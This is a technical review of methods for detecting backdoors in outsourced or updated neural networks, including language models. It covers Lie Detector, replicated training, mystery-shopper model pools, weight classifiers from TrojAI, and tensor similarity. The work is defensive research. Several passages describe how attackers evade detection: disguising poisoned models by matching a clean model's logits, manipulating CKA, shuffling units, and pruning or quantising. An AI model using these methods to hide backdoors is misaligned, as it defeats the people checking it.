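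For each attack on ResNet-18, Lie Detector tested 20 clean and 20 backdoored models. It detected every backdoored model with no false alarms in five of six combinations of attack and dataset. In the sixth, whose triggers differ from picture to picture, it detected 97.5% with 5% false alarms. *Neural Cleanse* detected between 10% and 87.5% in the same tests. On CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures, Lie Detector found 90% to 100% of backdoors, with false alarms of up to 10%. These results are strong, but the samples are small. By the sampling formula, if the true false-alarm rate were 14%, all 20 clean models would still pass about one time in twenty.

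A larger reservation is that the method assumes the providers, who may poison the data, don't know how the customer will check the models and don't interfere with the check. Wang and colleagues write that this keeps the method robust against adaptive attacks, but the assumption only excludes such attacks. A provider who knew about the CKA test could try to train against it, and Davari and colleagues showed that something close to this is feasible. They retrained an image classifier to give almost any chosen pattern of CKA scores between its own layers, using a second term in the loss to penalize changes to its outputs. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to about 85.4%, whether they pushed the scores up or down. They didn't try to match a second network or hide a backdoor, but they advise caution with CKA when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as it is for a customer of an untrusted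 provider.

Two models can also agree because they share a backdoor. If the data that the customer sent to both providers was already poisoned, both models will learn the backdoor and will agree even on inputs that contain the real trigger. A customer that has kept its old model can avoid this by using it as the second model, provided the old model is clean.

### Repeating the same update

Lie Detector doesn't measure how much clean models differ from one another. One way to keep that difference small is to have several parties run the same short stretch of training from the same checkpoint. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025), one server does all the training in short runs, and other servers repeat some of those runs at times the first server can't predict. Honest servers should return nearly the same model, with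 small differences caused by random ordering and hardware. A server that has also been training a backdoor into the model should return a noticeably different one.

The models returned by 16 servers form 120 pairs. If at least eight servers are honest, at least 28 of those pairs consist of two honest models, so the customer sorts the distances for all pairs and finds the 28 consecutive values with the least spread. The customer treats these as a sample of the differences between honest models and uses a statistical test to compare the main server's distances with them.

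The default distance, Zest, hides parts of some reference pictures and records which parts matter to each model's answer. The cosine of the outputs and linear CKA also worked. The method uses clean reference pictures and doesn't require a search for the trigger. When eight of 16 servers inserted different kinds of backdoors, it identified 99.6% of the malicious servers. This is good evidence that poisoned training can measurably change a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, at least when the honest servers' models are similar to each other.

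The method can also identify the run in which a server inserted the backdoor, but only if the customer had that run repeated. On CIFAR-10, training consisted of 45 runs of 2,000 steps. Having two extra servers repeat nine of those runs adds 40% to the total training and gives a one-in-five chance of covering a backdoor inserted in a single run. The chance should be higher in practice, because later training may erase a backdoor inserted in only one run, which gives a malicious server reason to poison several. The method assumes that malicious servers don't collude or use the same backdoor, and, like Lie Detector, it can't detect poison in the customer's own data.

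### The mystery shopper's pool of models

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, consider a case where the comparison must allow for more variation. A consumer protection authority poses as a customer and asks a company to train a model on data the authority supplies, using a recipe the authority knows. The authority wants to find out whether the company adds a semantic backdoor. The trigger for such a backdoor is a whole category of natural images instead of a fixed pattern, so a search like Lie Detector's has no patch to recover. In one example, a classifier of animals and vehicles labels pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses.

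Parallel computation and rounding make it impossible or very expensive to repeat a training run exactly, so an honest company's network will differ somewhat from one the authority trains itself. The authority therefore can't check for an exact match, and needs a distance that treats clean models from different random starting points as close together. This rules out some established methods, such as IPGuard, which was designed to detect stolen models. IPGuard compares models' answers on inputs near the boundary between two classes, but those boundaries move a great deal when the starting point changes, so an authority using it would wrongly accuse honest companies.

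To learn what normal variation looks like, the authority trains 14 clean models with different random seeds and 14 poisoned ones. It chooses its own backdoors for the poisoned models because it can't know the company's. On CIFAR-10, Berta and colleagues added pictures from a random category of another dataset to one of the ten classes. The backdoors worked on about 90% of the pictures meant to trigger them and didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary ones.

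They then tried five distances between two models' outputs on a single input: cross-entropy (closely related to KL divergence), KL divergence, the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between probabilities, the cosine distance between logits, and whether the predicted labels differ. To get one number for a set of inputs, they took the average, median, maximum or standard deviation of the individual distances. The standard deviation of the cosine distances between logits was the most reliable measure. A high standard deviation means that the two models agree closely on some inputs and much less on others.

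The suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models in the pool, and the authority calls it poisoned if the score exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold where it best separates the pool's own clean and poisoned models, as measured by Youden's J:

J = share of poisoned models caught + share of clean models passed − 1

J is about 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, the share of correct verdicts is (J + 1)/2, so a J of 0.86 means 26 right out of 28. Berta and colleagues tested each model against a threshold set using the other 27. The table gives J for different kinds of input, on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool by slightly altering each training picture to mislead it.

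| Inputs for the comparison | CIFAR-10, normal training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, normal training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Test pictures altered to mislead the model | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Pictures generated from the suspect model | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Training set | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
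| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The first row is a passive comparison on clean pictures, and it works about as well as anything else. K-Arm, which inspects a single model for small triggers, scored 0.36 on the normally trained CIFAR-10 models and 0 on the other three groups. The sampling argument still holds, because the test pictures never set off the backdoor. They show that adding a foreign category to one class has slightly changed how the model scores everything else. The authority can detect such a small change only because it knows how much clean models vary.

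These numbers may be somewhat too high, since Berta and colleagues chose the distance and the standard deviation after seeing how every combination performed on these pools. Even a perfect 28 out of 28 is compatible with a true J of about 0.80. On a face dataset with 100 classes, J fell to 0.50 with the test set and 0.07 with generated pictures. A high score shows only that the company departed from the recipe, so a company that saved money by training for fewer rounds could fail the test without having planted a backdoor.

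### Hiding from the comparison

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Berta and colleagues also test a company that knows the detection method. The company first trains a clean model, then starts from those weights and trains a poisoned model to learn the backdoor while keeping its logits close to the clean model's on every clean training picture. Keeping the logits close is meant to reduce the difference that a passive comparison measures.

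The defence generates pictures from the suspect model. Starting from a training picture of a horse, for example, a program searches for a set of internal features that the model would confidently classify as a horse but that points away from the features of the original picture. A second network then learns to produce an image with those features. For the model that labels fruit as horses, these images look rather like fruit. Clean models respond to them quite differently, so the distance between the suspect model and the clean ones grows. The search uses only the suspect model, and the comparison with the clean ones comes afterwards.

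In a mixed test of 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, 15 of them disguised in this way, the ordinary test set gave 37 correct verdicts out of 50 (J = 0.48) and generated pictures gave 43 (J = 0.72). Both results come from an enlarged pool of 180 models that included disguised ones. With pools of 28, J averaged 0.39 for the ordinary test set and 0.68 for generated pictures.

Jia and colleagues also tried disguised attacks, in which the malicious server trained its model to stay close to a clean one. The server failed to evade Zest even when it knew the reference pictures. However, the honest models all started from one checkpoint and trained only briefly, so they varied less, which made a malicious server's model easier to detect. In Berta and colleagues' experiments, the more weight the company put on imitating the clean model, the less reliably the backdoor worked.

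## Comparing raw weights

Comparing weights removes the need to choose test inputs, because a backdoor is in the weights whether or not anyone sets it off.

Let W be the reference model's weights written as one long list, W′ the later version's, and ΔW the difference W′ − W. The ratio ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, where ‖·‖ is the length, or norm, of a list, gives the size of the change relative to the original weights. The matrix cosine is the cosine similarity of W and W′. If W is (3, 4) and W′ is (3, 5), ‖ΔW‖ is 1, a fifth of ‖W‖, and the cosine is 0.995. Doubling every weight would make ‖ΔW‖ as large as ‖W‖ but leave the cosine at exactly 1, so it is worth computing both measures.

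Both numbers mostly reflect the largest layers. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues give the example of a model with 64 weights in a normalisation layer and 20 million in its token embedding table. An update could completely change the normalisation layer and hardly affect the cosine for the whole network. A defender can avoid this problem by comparing one layer at a time.

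### The same function from different weights

A more serious problem is that very different weights can compute the same function. Take a tiny network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Its first-layer weights are [[1, 0], [0, 1]], with one row per hidden unit, so each hidden unit copies one input. The output is twice the first hidden unit plus three times the second.

Swapping the two units changes the first layer to [[0, 1], [1, 0]] and the output weights from (2, 3) to (3, 2). For the inputs 5 and 1, the original network computes 2·5 + 3·1 and the rearranged one computes 3·1 + 2·5, both of which equal 13. The two networks agree on every other input too. Yet the cosine between their first-layer matrices is 0, and ‖ΔW‖ for that layer is 2, more than the norm of the layer itself (1.41).

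Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, is a weight-space symmetry: it changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Even ten hidden units have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and training from a random start is equally likely to produce any of them.

Rescaling a ReLU unit also changes its weights without changing the network's output. One can multiply the unit's incoming weights and any bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. ReLU only replaces negative numbers with zero, so ten times the input gives ten times the output, and the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase. A unit with incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weight 3 is therefore equivalent to one with 10, 20 and 0.3. The cosine similarity between these two sets of weights is 0.61, and the norm of their difference is more than five times the norm of the original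 weights.

An attacker could shuffle a network's units before handing it over, and Reese and colleagues note that detector designers often assume attackers can do this. Shuffling would hide a backdoor's contribution to ΔW among many harmless differences. But it would also look odd in a supposedly routine update, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder units.

### Within one training run

Fine-tuning changes the old weights in small steps, so it is unlikely to swap the positions of two units, such as unit 10 and unit 57. Subtracting the weights entry by entry therefore usually compares each unit with its own earlier version. For this reason, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues think the matrix cosine may work for tracking a single training run, but they expect it to fail on models trained separately.

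The matrix cosine has been an insensitive measure even within a single training run. Across 101 checkpoints of a small language model, it separated only the earliest ones from the rest, although the model's predictions kept changing for most of training. It also shifted only weakly when a house-number classifier was poisoned.

One possible reason is that the matrix cosine counts weight changes that cancel in the output. Suppose two hidden units have identical incoming weights, so they always produce the same value h, and their outgoing weights are 2 and 3. Together they add 5h to the output. If an update changes the outgoing weights to 1 and 4, the units still add 5h, but ΔW is not zero.

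Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe a similar cancellation in layers that multiply inputs together. If a layer adds up terms of the form A_jk · x_j · x_k, an update can add 1 to A_12 and subtract 1 from A_21 without changing the output, because x_1x_2 − x_2x_1 is always zero. Tensor similarity is unaffected by such changes, but it works only for networks made of multiplicative layers.

### Sorting, aligning and subtracting

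For other networks, the simplest partial fix is to compare only quantities that don't depend on the order of the units, such as a layer's mean weight, largest weight or singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

Sorting keeps more of the information. It lists all the weights of a layer from smallest to largest, so [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and [[0, 1], [1, 0]] both become (0, 0, 1, 1) and their cosine similarity is 1. But sorting can hide real differences, because [[1, 1], [0, 0]] also becomes (0, 0, 1, 1), even though its first unit adds the two inputs and its second does nothing. Sorting also doesn't undo rescaling. Dividing each layer's weights by their standard deviation undoes it if every unit in the layer was scaled by the same factor, but not if only some were.

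Alignment tries to keep the positions. It reorders the second network's units to match the first network's as closely as possible, then compares the weights. In the tiny network, this would swap the units back and restore a cosine of 1. Separately trained networks may have no exact match, since their units don't necessarily compute the same things. Huster and colleagues tried aligning models before looking for backdoors and found that it didn't reliably work better than sorting.

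When many models descend from one ancestor, a defender can subtract the ancestor's weights from each model's weights and compare the resulting ΔWs. Without this step, clean and poisoned models look nearly identical because they inherited the same weights. Subtraction doesn't help with shuffled units, however, and it works only if the models actually share an ancestor.

### A classifier trained on weights

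The matrix cosine does not account for which weights a backdoor is likely to change. Huster and colleagues tried to learn this from example networks from TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that Reese and colleagues describe.

Huster and colleagues began with the plausible idea that poisoned models should have larger weights, because they must react strongly to a small trigger. Among image classifiers from one of the programme's competitions, the average norm of the layers was useless for detecting poisoning, with an accuracy of 50%. But when the researchers gave a standard classifier the norm of each layer separately, it classified 64% of unseen models correctly. Poisoning had evidently affected the pattern of norms, though the researchers had no strong explanation for why.

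Their main method goes down to individual weights. It needs a set of models with the same architecture, each labelled clean or poisoned, and in its basic form works like this:

1. Subtract the common ancestor's weights, if there is one, and normalise each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) by its standard deviation.
2. Train a small classifier on each tensor separately and keep the 25 tensors that best separate clean from poisoned models held out of training.
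3. Within those tensors, test every weight on its own and keep the 1,000 that separate the two groups best.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those 1,000 numbers. It multiplies each by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model is poisoned.

TrojAI ran its competitions in numbered rounds and scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares the basic classifier with the best rival in each round:

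| Round and task | Linear classifier | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These are impressive results for such a simple method, especially since most rivals had tailored their detectors to each round. They may slightly overstate how well the method works, because Huster and colleagues tried seven versions and the table shows the one that was most reliable on these rounds. Not subtracting the ancestor lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15. It made no difference in the reinforcement-learning rounds, where the networks started from random weights and so had no ancestor to subtract.

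The classifier failed in Round 13 because the test models differed from the training models and had different triggers, so what it had learned no longer applied. The only detector to score above 0.8 in that round worked by reconstructing triggers.

Huster and colleagues also tested whether sorting helps. The networks in the first four rows of this table started from random weights, while those in the last three began as standard pretrained models:

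| Models | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs, vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

This is roughly what the symmetry argument predicts, since a weight's position is informative mainly when the models share an ancestor. CIFAR-100 is an exception, because the classifier separated those models perfectly even without sorting. The harm from sorting fine-tuned models' weights is also less certain than the last rows suggest, because the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on the official leaderboard for round 11.

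The biggest practical obstacle is getting enough labelled models. The method generally needs about 50 per architecture. Round 9 provided only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the classifiers did poorly. Adding the organisers' test models roughly quadrupled the supply but raised the average AUC only to 0.77.

A company with a trusted old model could make its own training examples by fine-tuning that model many times, inserting backdoors of its own design in half of the runs. It could then train the classifier on the resulting ΔWs. This would take little compute for a small image classifier but a great deal for a large language model. The company would also be relying on the attacker's backdoor resembling its own. Some evidence from small networks that classify pictures of clothing is encouraging. After training on one kind of trigger, the classifier with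 sorting detected another kind with an AUC between 0.83 and 1.00. However, the Round 13 results suggest that a classifier can't be relied on to detect kinds of trigger it wasn't trained on.

### What the TrojAI programme concluded

Reese and colleagues judge in their final report on the programme that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models, when the defender has a reference set of other models to learn from. They found it much less effective on large, complex networks.

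One team trained classifiers on summary statistics of the weights. Its AUC was 0.99 in the first malware-detection round and 0.95 in a language round, but 0.75 in round 13 and 0.72 in the third malware round. Checking all the models took about ten minutes in the first malware round and 34 hours in round 13, because the team extracted many more features in round 13.

The same team held the dataset and trigger type fixed and found that detection got worse as the networks got larger. They attribute this to large networks having more places to put a backdoor, so many tiny changes can add up to a strong effect, whereas a small network needs larger changes to individual weights. In round 9, Huster and colleagues similarly found that their classifier detected backdoors more easily in simpler question-answering models. Neither result completely isolates the effect of size, because larger networks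 also give a classifier more features, so it needs more examples to avoid overfitting, and different architectures aren't strictly comparable.

Overfitting was a problem throughout the programme. Many detectors worked on a new architecture or dataset, but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. This matters when comparing versions, because a company may well change these settings between honest updates. Reese and colleagues also warn that pruning a network, or storing its weights at lower precision, can hide a backdoor's traces or produce similar ones.

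As models grew, the most successful approach was trigger inversion, which searches for a working trigger as Lie Detector does, but uses a single model. In the large-language-model round of April 2024, two teams using inversion methods reached an AUC of 1.00. One of them searched for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tried each token in the vocabulary as a first word and checked whether the model continued with unusual certainty. The evaluators then tried the best detectors from the four teams with perfect scores on 12 models whose backdoors had worked too rarely to qualify for the round, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. The programme left models with more than seven billion parameters largely unexplored.

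Weight analysis may still be useful as a first check. Once someone has trained the classifier, checking another model takes little computation, but the result is only a probability that the model is poisoned, with no trigger to prove it. One of the programme's teams suggests using weight analysis to screen models quickly, then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones.

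## Tensor similarity: comparing functions through their weights

Different weights can compute the same function, and sorting and aligning the weights only partly solves this problem. There is a cleaner solution for networks that only add and multiply. The outputs of such a network are polynomials in its inputs, and anyone with the weights can calculate the coefficients. Two polynomials are the same function exactly when their coefficients match, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare coefficients and call the resulting score tensor similarity.

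### A layer that multiplies

An ordinary hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix and applies a function such as ReLU to each result. A bilinear layer multiplies the input x by two matrices, L and R, and then multiplies the two results together entry by entry, which the symbol ⊙ stands for. A third matrix, D, combines these products into the outputs:

output = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

With two inputs, one hidden unit, L = (1, 0), R = (1, 1) and D = 1, L gives x_1 and R gives x_1 + x_2, so the output is x_1(x_1 + x_2) = x_1² + x_1x_2. In a layer of any size, each output is a sum of products of two inputs, so the layer can't compute a plain x_1 or a constant, and it gives the same output for x and −x. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, remove these limits by adding an extra input that is always 1, so that 1 · x_1 is also a product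 of two inputs.

The weight tensor is the table of coefficients. Its entry for output k and inputs i and j is

A_kij = sum over hidden units h of D_kh · L_hi · R_hj

For a single output, this is a square grid with a row and a column for each input. The grid for x_1(x_1 + x_2) is [[1, 1], [0, 0]].

Computing this table already removes some of the ambiguity in the raw weights. Reordering the hidden units changes only the order of the terms in the sum. Multiplying a row of L by ten and dividing the matching row of R by ten leaves their products unchanged.

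But x_1x_2 equals x_2x_1, so its coefficient can go in either of two cells or be split between them. Swapping L and R in the example changes the grid to [[1, 0], [1, 0]] without changing the function, yet the cosine between the two grids is only 1/2. The raw weights, written as L followed by R, change from (1, 0, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 1, 0), and their cosine is only slightly higher, at 2/3.

Symmetrisation deals with this by averaging each cell with its mirror image across the diagonal:

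A^sym_kij = ½(A_kij + A_kji)

Both grids then become [[1, ½], [½, 0]]. Averaging discards only the differences between mirrored cells, and these always cancel in the output, as Pearce and colleagues also point out.

Networks normally store L, R and D instead of the full weight tensor. *Bilinear*, a page in an online guide to these networks, explains that a full tensor needs n³ weights for n inputs and n outputs, which is often too many. With 128 inputs, 128 outputs and 256 hidden units, the full tensor has about 2.1 million weights, while L, R and D together have about 98,000.

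### The cosine between two polynomials

Tensor similarity is the cosine between two symmetrised weight tensors, each treated as one long list:

similarity = ⟨A^sym, B^sym⟩ / (‖A^sym‖ · ‖B^sym‖)

Here ⟨A, B⟩, the inner product, is the dot product of the two lists.

Suppose a clean model computes f = x_1² and a later version computes g = x_1² + x_1x_2, where x_2 is 0 in all clean data. The second input is like the corner of Gu and colleagues' digit pictures, which is dark unless an attacker lights it up. Both models output x_1² on clean data, so their output similarity is 1 however many clean inputs the defender tries. The symmetrised grids are [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and [[1, ½], [½, 0]]. Their inner product is 1 and their lengths are 1 and √1.5, so the tensor similarity is 1/√1.5, or about 0.82. Because tensor similarity is calculated from the weights, without any data, it reflects the extra term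 even though that term is 0 on every clean input.

The raw weights of f, with L and R both (1, 0), also have a cosine of 0.82 with those of g. But the raw weights of g and its swapped copy have a cosine of only 0.67, so by this measure a rearrangement with no effect is a bigger change than the backdoor.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues claim that tensor similarity is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. For a single layer, this follows from two facts. A cosine is 1 only if one list is a positive multiple of the other, and the polynomial determines every cell of the symmetrised grid. Each diagonal cell is the coefficient of x_i², and each cell off the diagonal is half the coefficient of x_ix_j. Equal functions therefore have equal grids, even if their weights differ.

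However, the guarantee applies to logits, not to the probabilities that a classifier computes from them. If one of two classes has a logit 1 higher than the other, its probability is 73%. Doubling every logit raises that to 88%, but the similarity to the original network is still 1. Adding the same polynomial to every class's logit doesn't change the probabilities but can lower the similarity.

### Agreement on random inputs

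A cosine between lists of coefficients has no obvious meaning in terms of behaviour. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also derive a version that does. Imagine drawing each input independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and running both networks on the result. The Gaussian version of tensor similarity is

E[f · g] / √(E[f²] · E[g²])

where E is the average over all such inputs. It is the cosine similarity of the two networks' outputs on an unlimited supply of random inputs, but nobody has to sample any. For one bilinear layer with no constant input and a single output,

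E[f · g] = 2⟨A, B⟩ + tr(A) · tr(B)

where A and B are the symmetrised grids and tr(A), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of A. With several outputs, one adds up this quantity over them.

The formula comes from multiplying out f · g, which gives terms with four inputs each. The average of such a term is zero unless its inputs match up in pairs, and four inputs can be paired in three ways. Two of these pair each input of f with an input of g, and together they give 2⟨A, B⟩. The third pairs the inputs of f with each other and the inputs of g with each other, which gives the trace term. The paper extends this counting to polynomials of any degree.

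In the example both traces are 1, so E[f · g] is 2 · 1 + 1, or 3. E[f²] is also 3, and E[g²] is 2 · 1.5 + 1, or 4. The similarity is therefore 3/√12, or about 0.87. It is higher than 0.82 because the trace is also a network's average output on random inputs, and Gaussian similarity counts agreement in that average. The effect can be large. The functions x_1² and x_2² share no terms and have a plain tensor similarity of 0, but their Gaussian similarity is 1/3 because neither is ever negative. For a single layer, the two versions reach 1 in the same cases. Below 1 they differ, so a threshold chosen for one doesn't carry over to the other.

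Photographs and sentences are not normally distributed, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much the assumption of normality matters. They trained small bilinear networks to find the position of the second-largest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine different distributions. They used five random starts for each distribution and 14 checkpoints per network, and compared the tensor score for pairs of networks with the cosine similarity of their outputs on the data. The two measures had a correlation above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions, including one in which the four numbers depended on each other.

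The exception was a distribution in which the last number was always −10, where the correlation was 0.61. The last number could never be the second largest, so many weights didn't affect the answer. But this is also the case most like a backdoor, because part of the input never varies in the data, so a defender would want the weight-based score to differ from the data-based one.

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the checkpoints run from early in training to the end, and ranking pairs that differ so widely is much easier than separating two nearly identical versions. Many of the networks were also poor at their task. On six distributions, their accuracy never rose above about 50%, mainly because the layer gives the same output for x and −x, while reversing the signs turns the second-largest number into the third-largest.

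### One output, or one change, at a time

A similarity score for the whole network can hide a change that affects only one class. Suppose a classifier has ten classes whose parts of the tensor have equal norm, and an update replaces one class's part with an orthogonal one of the same norm. The other nine parts still match, so the similarity is 0.9 for the whole network but 0 for the altered class.

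A class's tensor slice is the part of the tensor for that class. To extract it, we keep only that class's row of the output weights. A defender who doesn't know which class an attacker is targeting can compute all the slices and look for one that has changed more than the others.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues demonstrated this on forgetting. They trained a classifier of house numbers on the digits 0 to 4, added the digits 5 to 9 one at a time, later removed 9 from the training data, and then put it back. The slice for 9 after its removal resembled the slices from before the network had ever seen a 9, and was nearly at right angles to those from the stages with 9 in the data. CKA on the logits and the matrix cosine showed the same events much more faintly. Forgetting is an easier test than a backdoor, though, because a network that has forgotten what a 9 looks like fails on ordinary pictures,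 which a backdoored network should still recognise.

Comparing the slice for one class can also miss a backdoor, because a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. An attacker can favour class 9 by raising its logit or by lowering the other nine equally, and lowering the others leaves the slice for 9 unchanged. Subtracting the average of all the slices from each one before comparing them fixes this.

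Coefficients also allow meaningful subtraction. In the worked example, g − f is x_1x_2, which is precisely the behaviour that the update added. With larger networks there is no need to write out the difference, since its length follows from inner products:

‖B − A‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2⟨A, B⟩

For f and g this gives 1 + 1.5 − 2, or 0.5.

Such a difference can serve as a template. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start, first on the digits 0 to 8 and then on all ten, and subtracted the earlier tensor from the later one. They then measured how similar each checkpoint of the original network was to this difference. The similarity fell when they removed 9 from the training data and recovered when they restored it, so the template had captured something both networks learn about nines.

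A defender could try to build templates for backdoors in the same way, by planting some and recording the differences, but a template responds only to similar polynomials. For example, if the defender's practice trigger used x_2 and the attacker's uses x_3, the added terms are x_1x_2 and x_1x_3, and their plain tensor similarity is 0. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say they have shown that they can detect changes more thoroughly than they have shown that they can attribute them to particular parts of a network.

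### More than one layer

Feeding one bilinear layer into another gives polynomials of degree 4, and each further layer doubles the degree. The full tensor soon becomes too large to store. A three-layer network with 128 inputs has 128⁸ coefficients for each output, about 70 quadrillion.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, draw such a network as a tree. The top layer takes two copies of the layer below, which takes two copies of the next, and all the copies in a layer share the same weights. This repetition makes it possible to compute inner products layer by layer without ever building the tensor. The method is known as the Gram recursion, after a standard name for a table of inner products. For two networks A and B it goes as follows:

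1. Begin with a table G that has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, with a row and a column for each input.
2. Using the weights of both networks' lowest layers, compute E = ½[(L_A G L_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G R_Bᵀ) + (L_A G R_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G L_Bᵀ)].
3. Replace G with D_A E D_Bᵀ. Each entry is now the inner product between one output of A's layer and one output of B's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each higher layer, using the new G.
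5. After the last layer, add up the diagonal of G to get ⟨A, B⟩.

Step 2 symmetrises by pairing L with R. Comparing g with itself gives L · L = 1, R · R = 2 and L · R = 1, so E = ½(1 · 2 + 1 · 1) = 1.5, as before. Computing a cosine takes three runs of the recursion, comparing A with B, A with itself and B with itself. If every layer has 128 outputs, G holds at most 16,384 numbers.

This shortcut has a drawback that the paper understates. The recursion symmetrises each layer separately, which does not cover every way of reordering the inputs. The paper acknowledges this but still extends the guarantee about a score of 1 to layer-by-layer symmetrisation. The following hand calculation, which is not from the paper, shows that the guarantee fails with two layers.

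Consider two networks that multiply four inputs together. In its lower layer, one network computes x_1x_2 and x_3x_4, and the other computes x_1x_3 and x_2x_4. In its upper layer, each network multiplies its two results. Since

(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4) = (x_1x_3)(x_2x_4)

the networks give the same output for every input. But the recursion begins by comparing the products in the lower layers. The products x_1x_2 and x_1x_3 have only one input in common, so their inner product is 0, and the same is true of the other three pairings. G is therefore all zeros after one layer and remains so after the next. Each network's inner product with itself is 1/8, so the similarity is 0 ÷ 1/8, which is 0. Two identical functions get the score of two unrelated ones.

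Four inputs have 24 possible orders. Symmetrising each layer allows swaps within a pair and a swap of the two pairs, which together produce only 8 of those orders. None of these 8 separates x_1 from x_2. Averaging over all 24 orders would give a similarity of 1, but in general this requires the full tensor, which is enormous. The exact Gaussian version also gives 1, because it depends only on the outputs.

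The recursion can also overstate similarity. Suppose one network computes x_1⁴ and another x_2⁴, and both also contain the terms 20(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4) − 20(x_1x_3)(x_2x_4), which always cancel and so don't affect either output. The recursion still counts these terms, with a squared length of 100 compared with 1 for the part that affects the output, and gives a similarity of 100/101, or 0.99. The exact Gaussian similarity is 0.09. Ordinary training does little to encourage large terms that cancel, and weight decay discourages them by penalising large weights. Still, only half of the guarantee holds for deep networks: a score of exactly 1 means that the functions are proportional.

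How much this matters depends on the experiment. The house-number networks and the networks that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113 each have one bilinear layer. Symmetrising one layer is complete, so neither kind of error can arise in these networks. According to the paper, its code uses contraction algorithms like the recursion, which suggests the plain version of the measure rather than the Gaussian one.

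The small language model whose later checkpoints the matrix cosine failed to separate is a different case, because it has two layers of bilinear attention. Tensor similarity showed blocks with sharp edges across its checkpoints, whereas the paper reports that existing measures generally had the same problem as the matrix cosine. One of them compared the model's logits on Gaussian noise, which with enough samples should come close to the exact Gaussian version of tensor similarity. If this measure also missed the later blocks, the recursion may have been detecting rearrangements that changed no output. Or the sample of noise may have been too small, since a few extreme inputs dominate the average in polynomials of such high degree. The researchers say they didn't explore what the extra changes correspond to, so the experiment is weak evidence that tensor similarity finds real changes in deep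 networks.

### Should random inputs count?

When the team announced its paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that for language models, much of the measured difference would come from how the models treat random strings. One of the researchers replied that the team saw this as an advantage, and added that the formula lets the user give more weight to inputs that resemble a chosen dataset.

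The researcher is right about finding backdoors, since an attacker picks a trigger because ordinary data don't contain it. But the reader's worry is also justified, because training on ordinary text does little to constrain how a model responds to gibberish, so a clean update may change those responses as much as a poisoned one does. The language model in the paper has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, which gives about 17 million ordered pairs, almost all of them meaningless. If the measure gives every pair equal weight, a real trigger has to stand out against harmless drift in all the others. How well it stands out also depends on how many input features the trigger combines.

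To weight the similarity by real data, the defender starts the recursion with the data's covariance matrix instead of the table of 1s and 0s. This matrix records how much each input varies and which inputs vary together. In the worked example, suppose x_1 has variance 1 in the clean data. Since x_2 is always 0, the covariance matrix is [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. Every contribution from x_2 vanishes, and the similarity between f and g rises from 0.82 to 1. If x_2 had a variance of 0.01, the similarity would still be 0.998.

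Weighting by clean data therefore has the same blind spot as testing on clean data. A defender could mix the covariance matrix with the original table, so that unusual inputs still count, but less. The mixture would need tuning on updates known to be clean, because too much weight on the clean data would hide the trigger and too little would let the drift affect the comparison again.

### The price of a polynomial network

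Most networks in use are not polynomials. The feed-forward layers of current language models usually resemble bilinear layers, but they pass one of the two products through a nonlinear function before multiplying them together. The most common design, SwiGLU, computes D(swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx). *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that one can still stack the three matrices of such a layer into one block of numbers. But unlike a bilinear layer's weight tensor, that block doesn't describe what the layer computes. Attention layers aren't polynomials either, because they use softmax, which involves exponentials.

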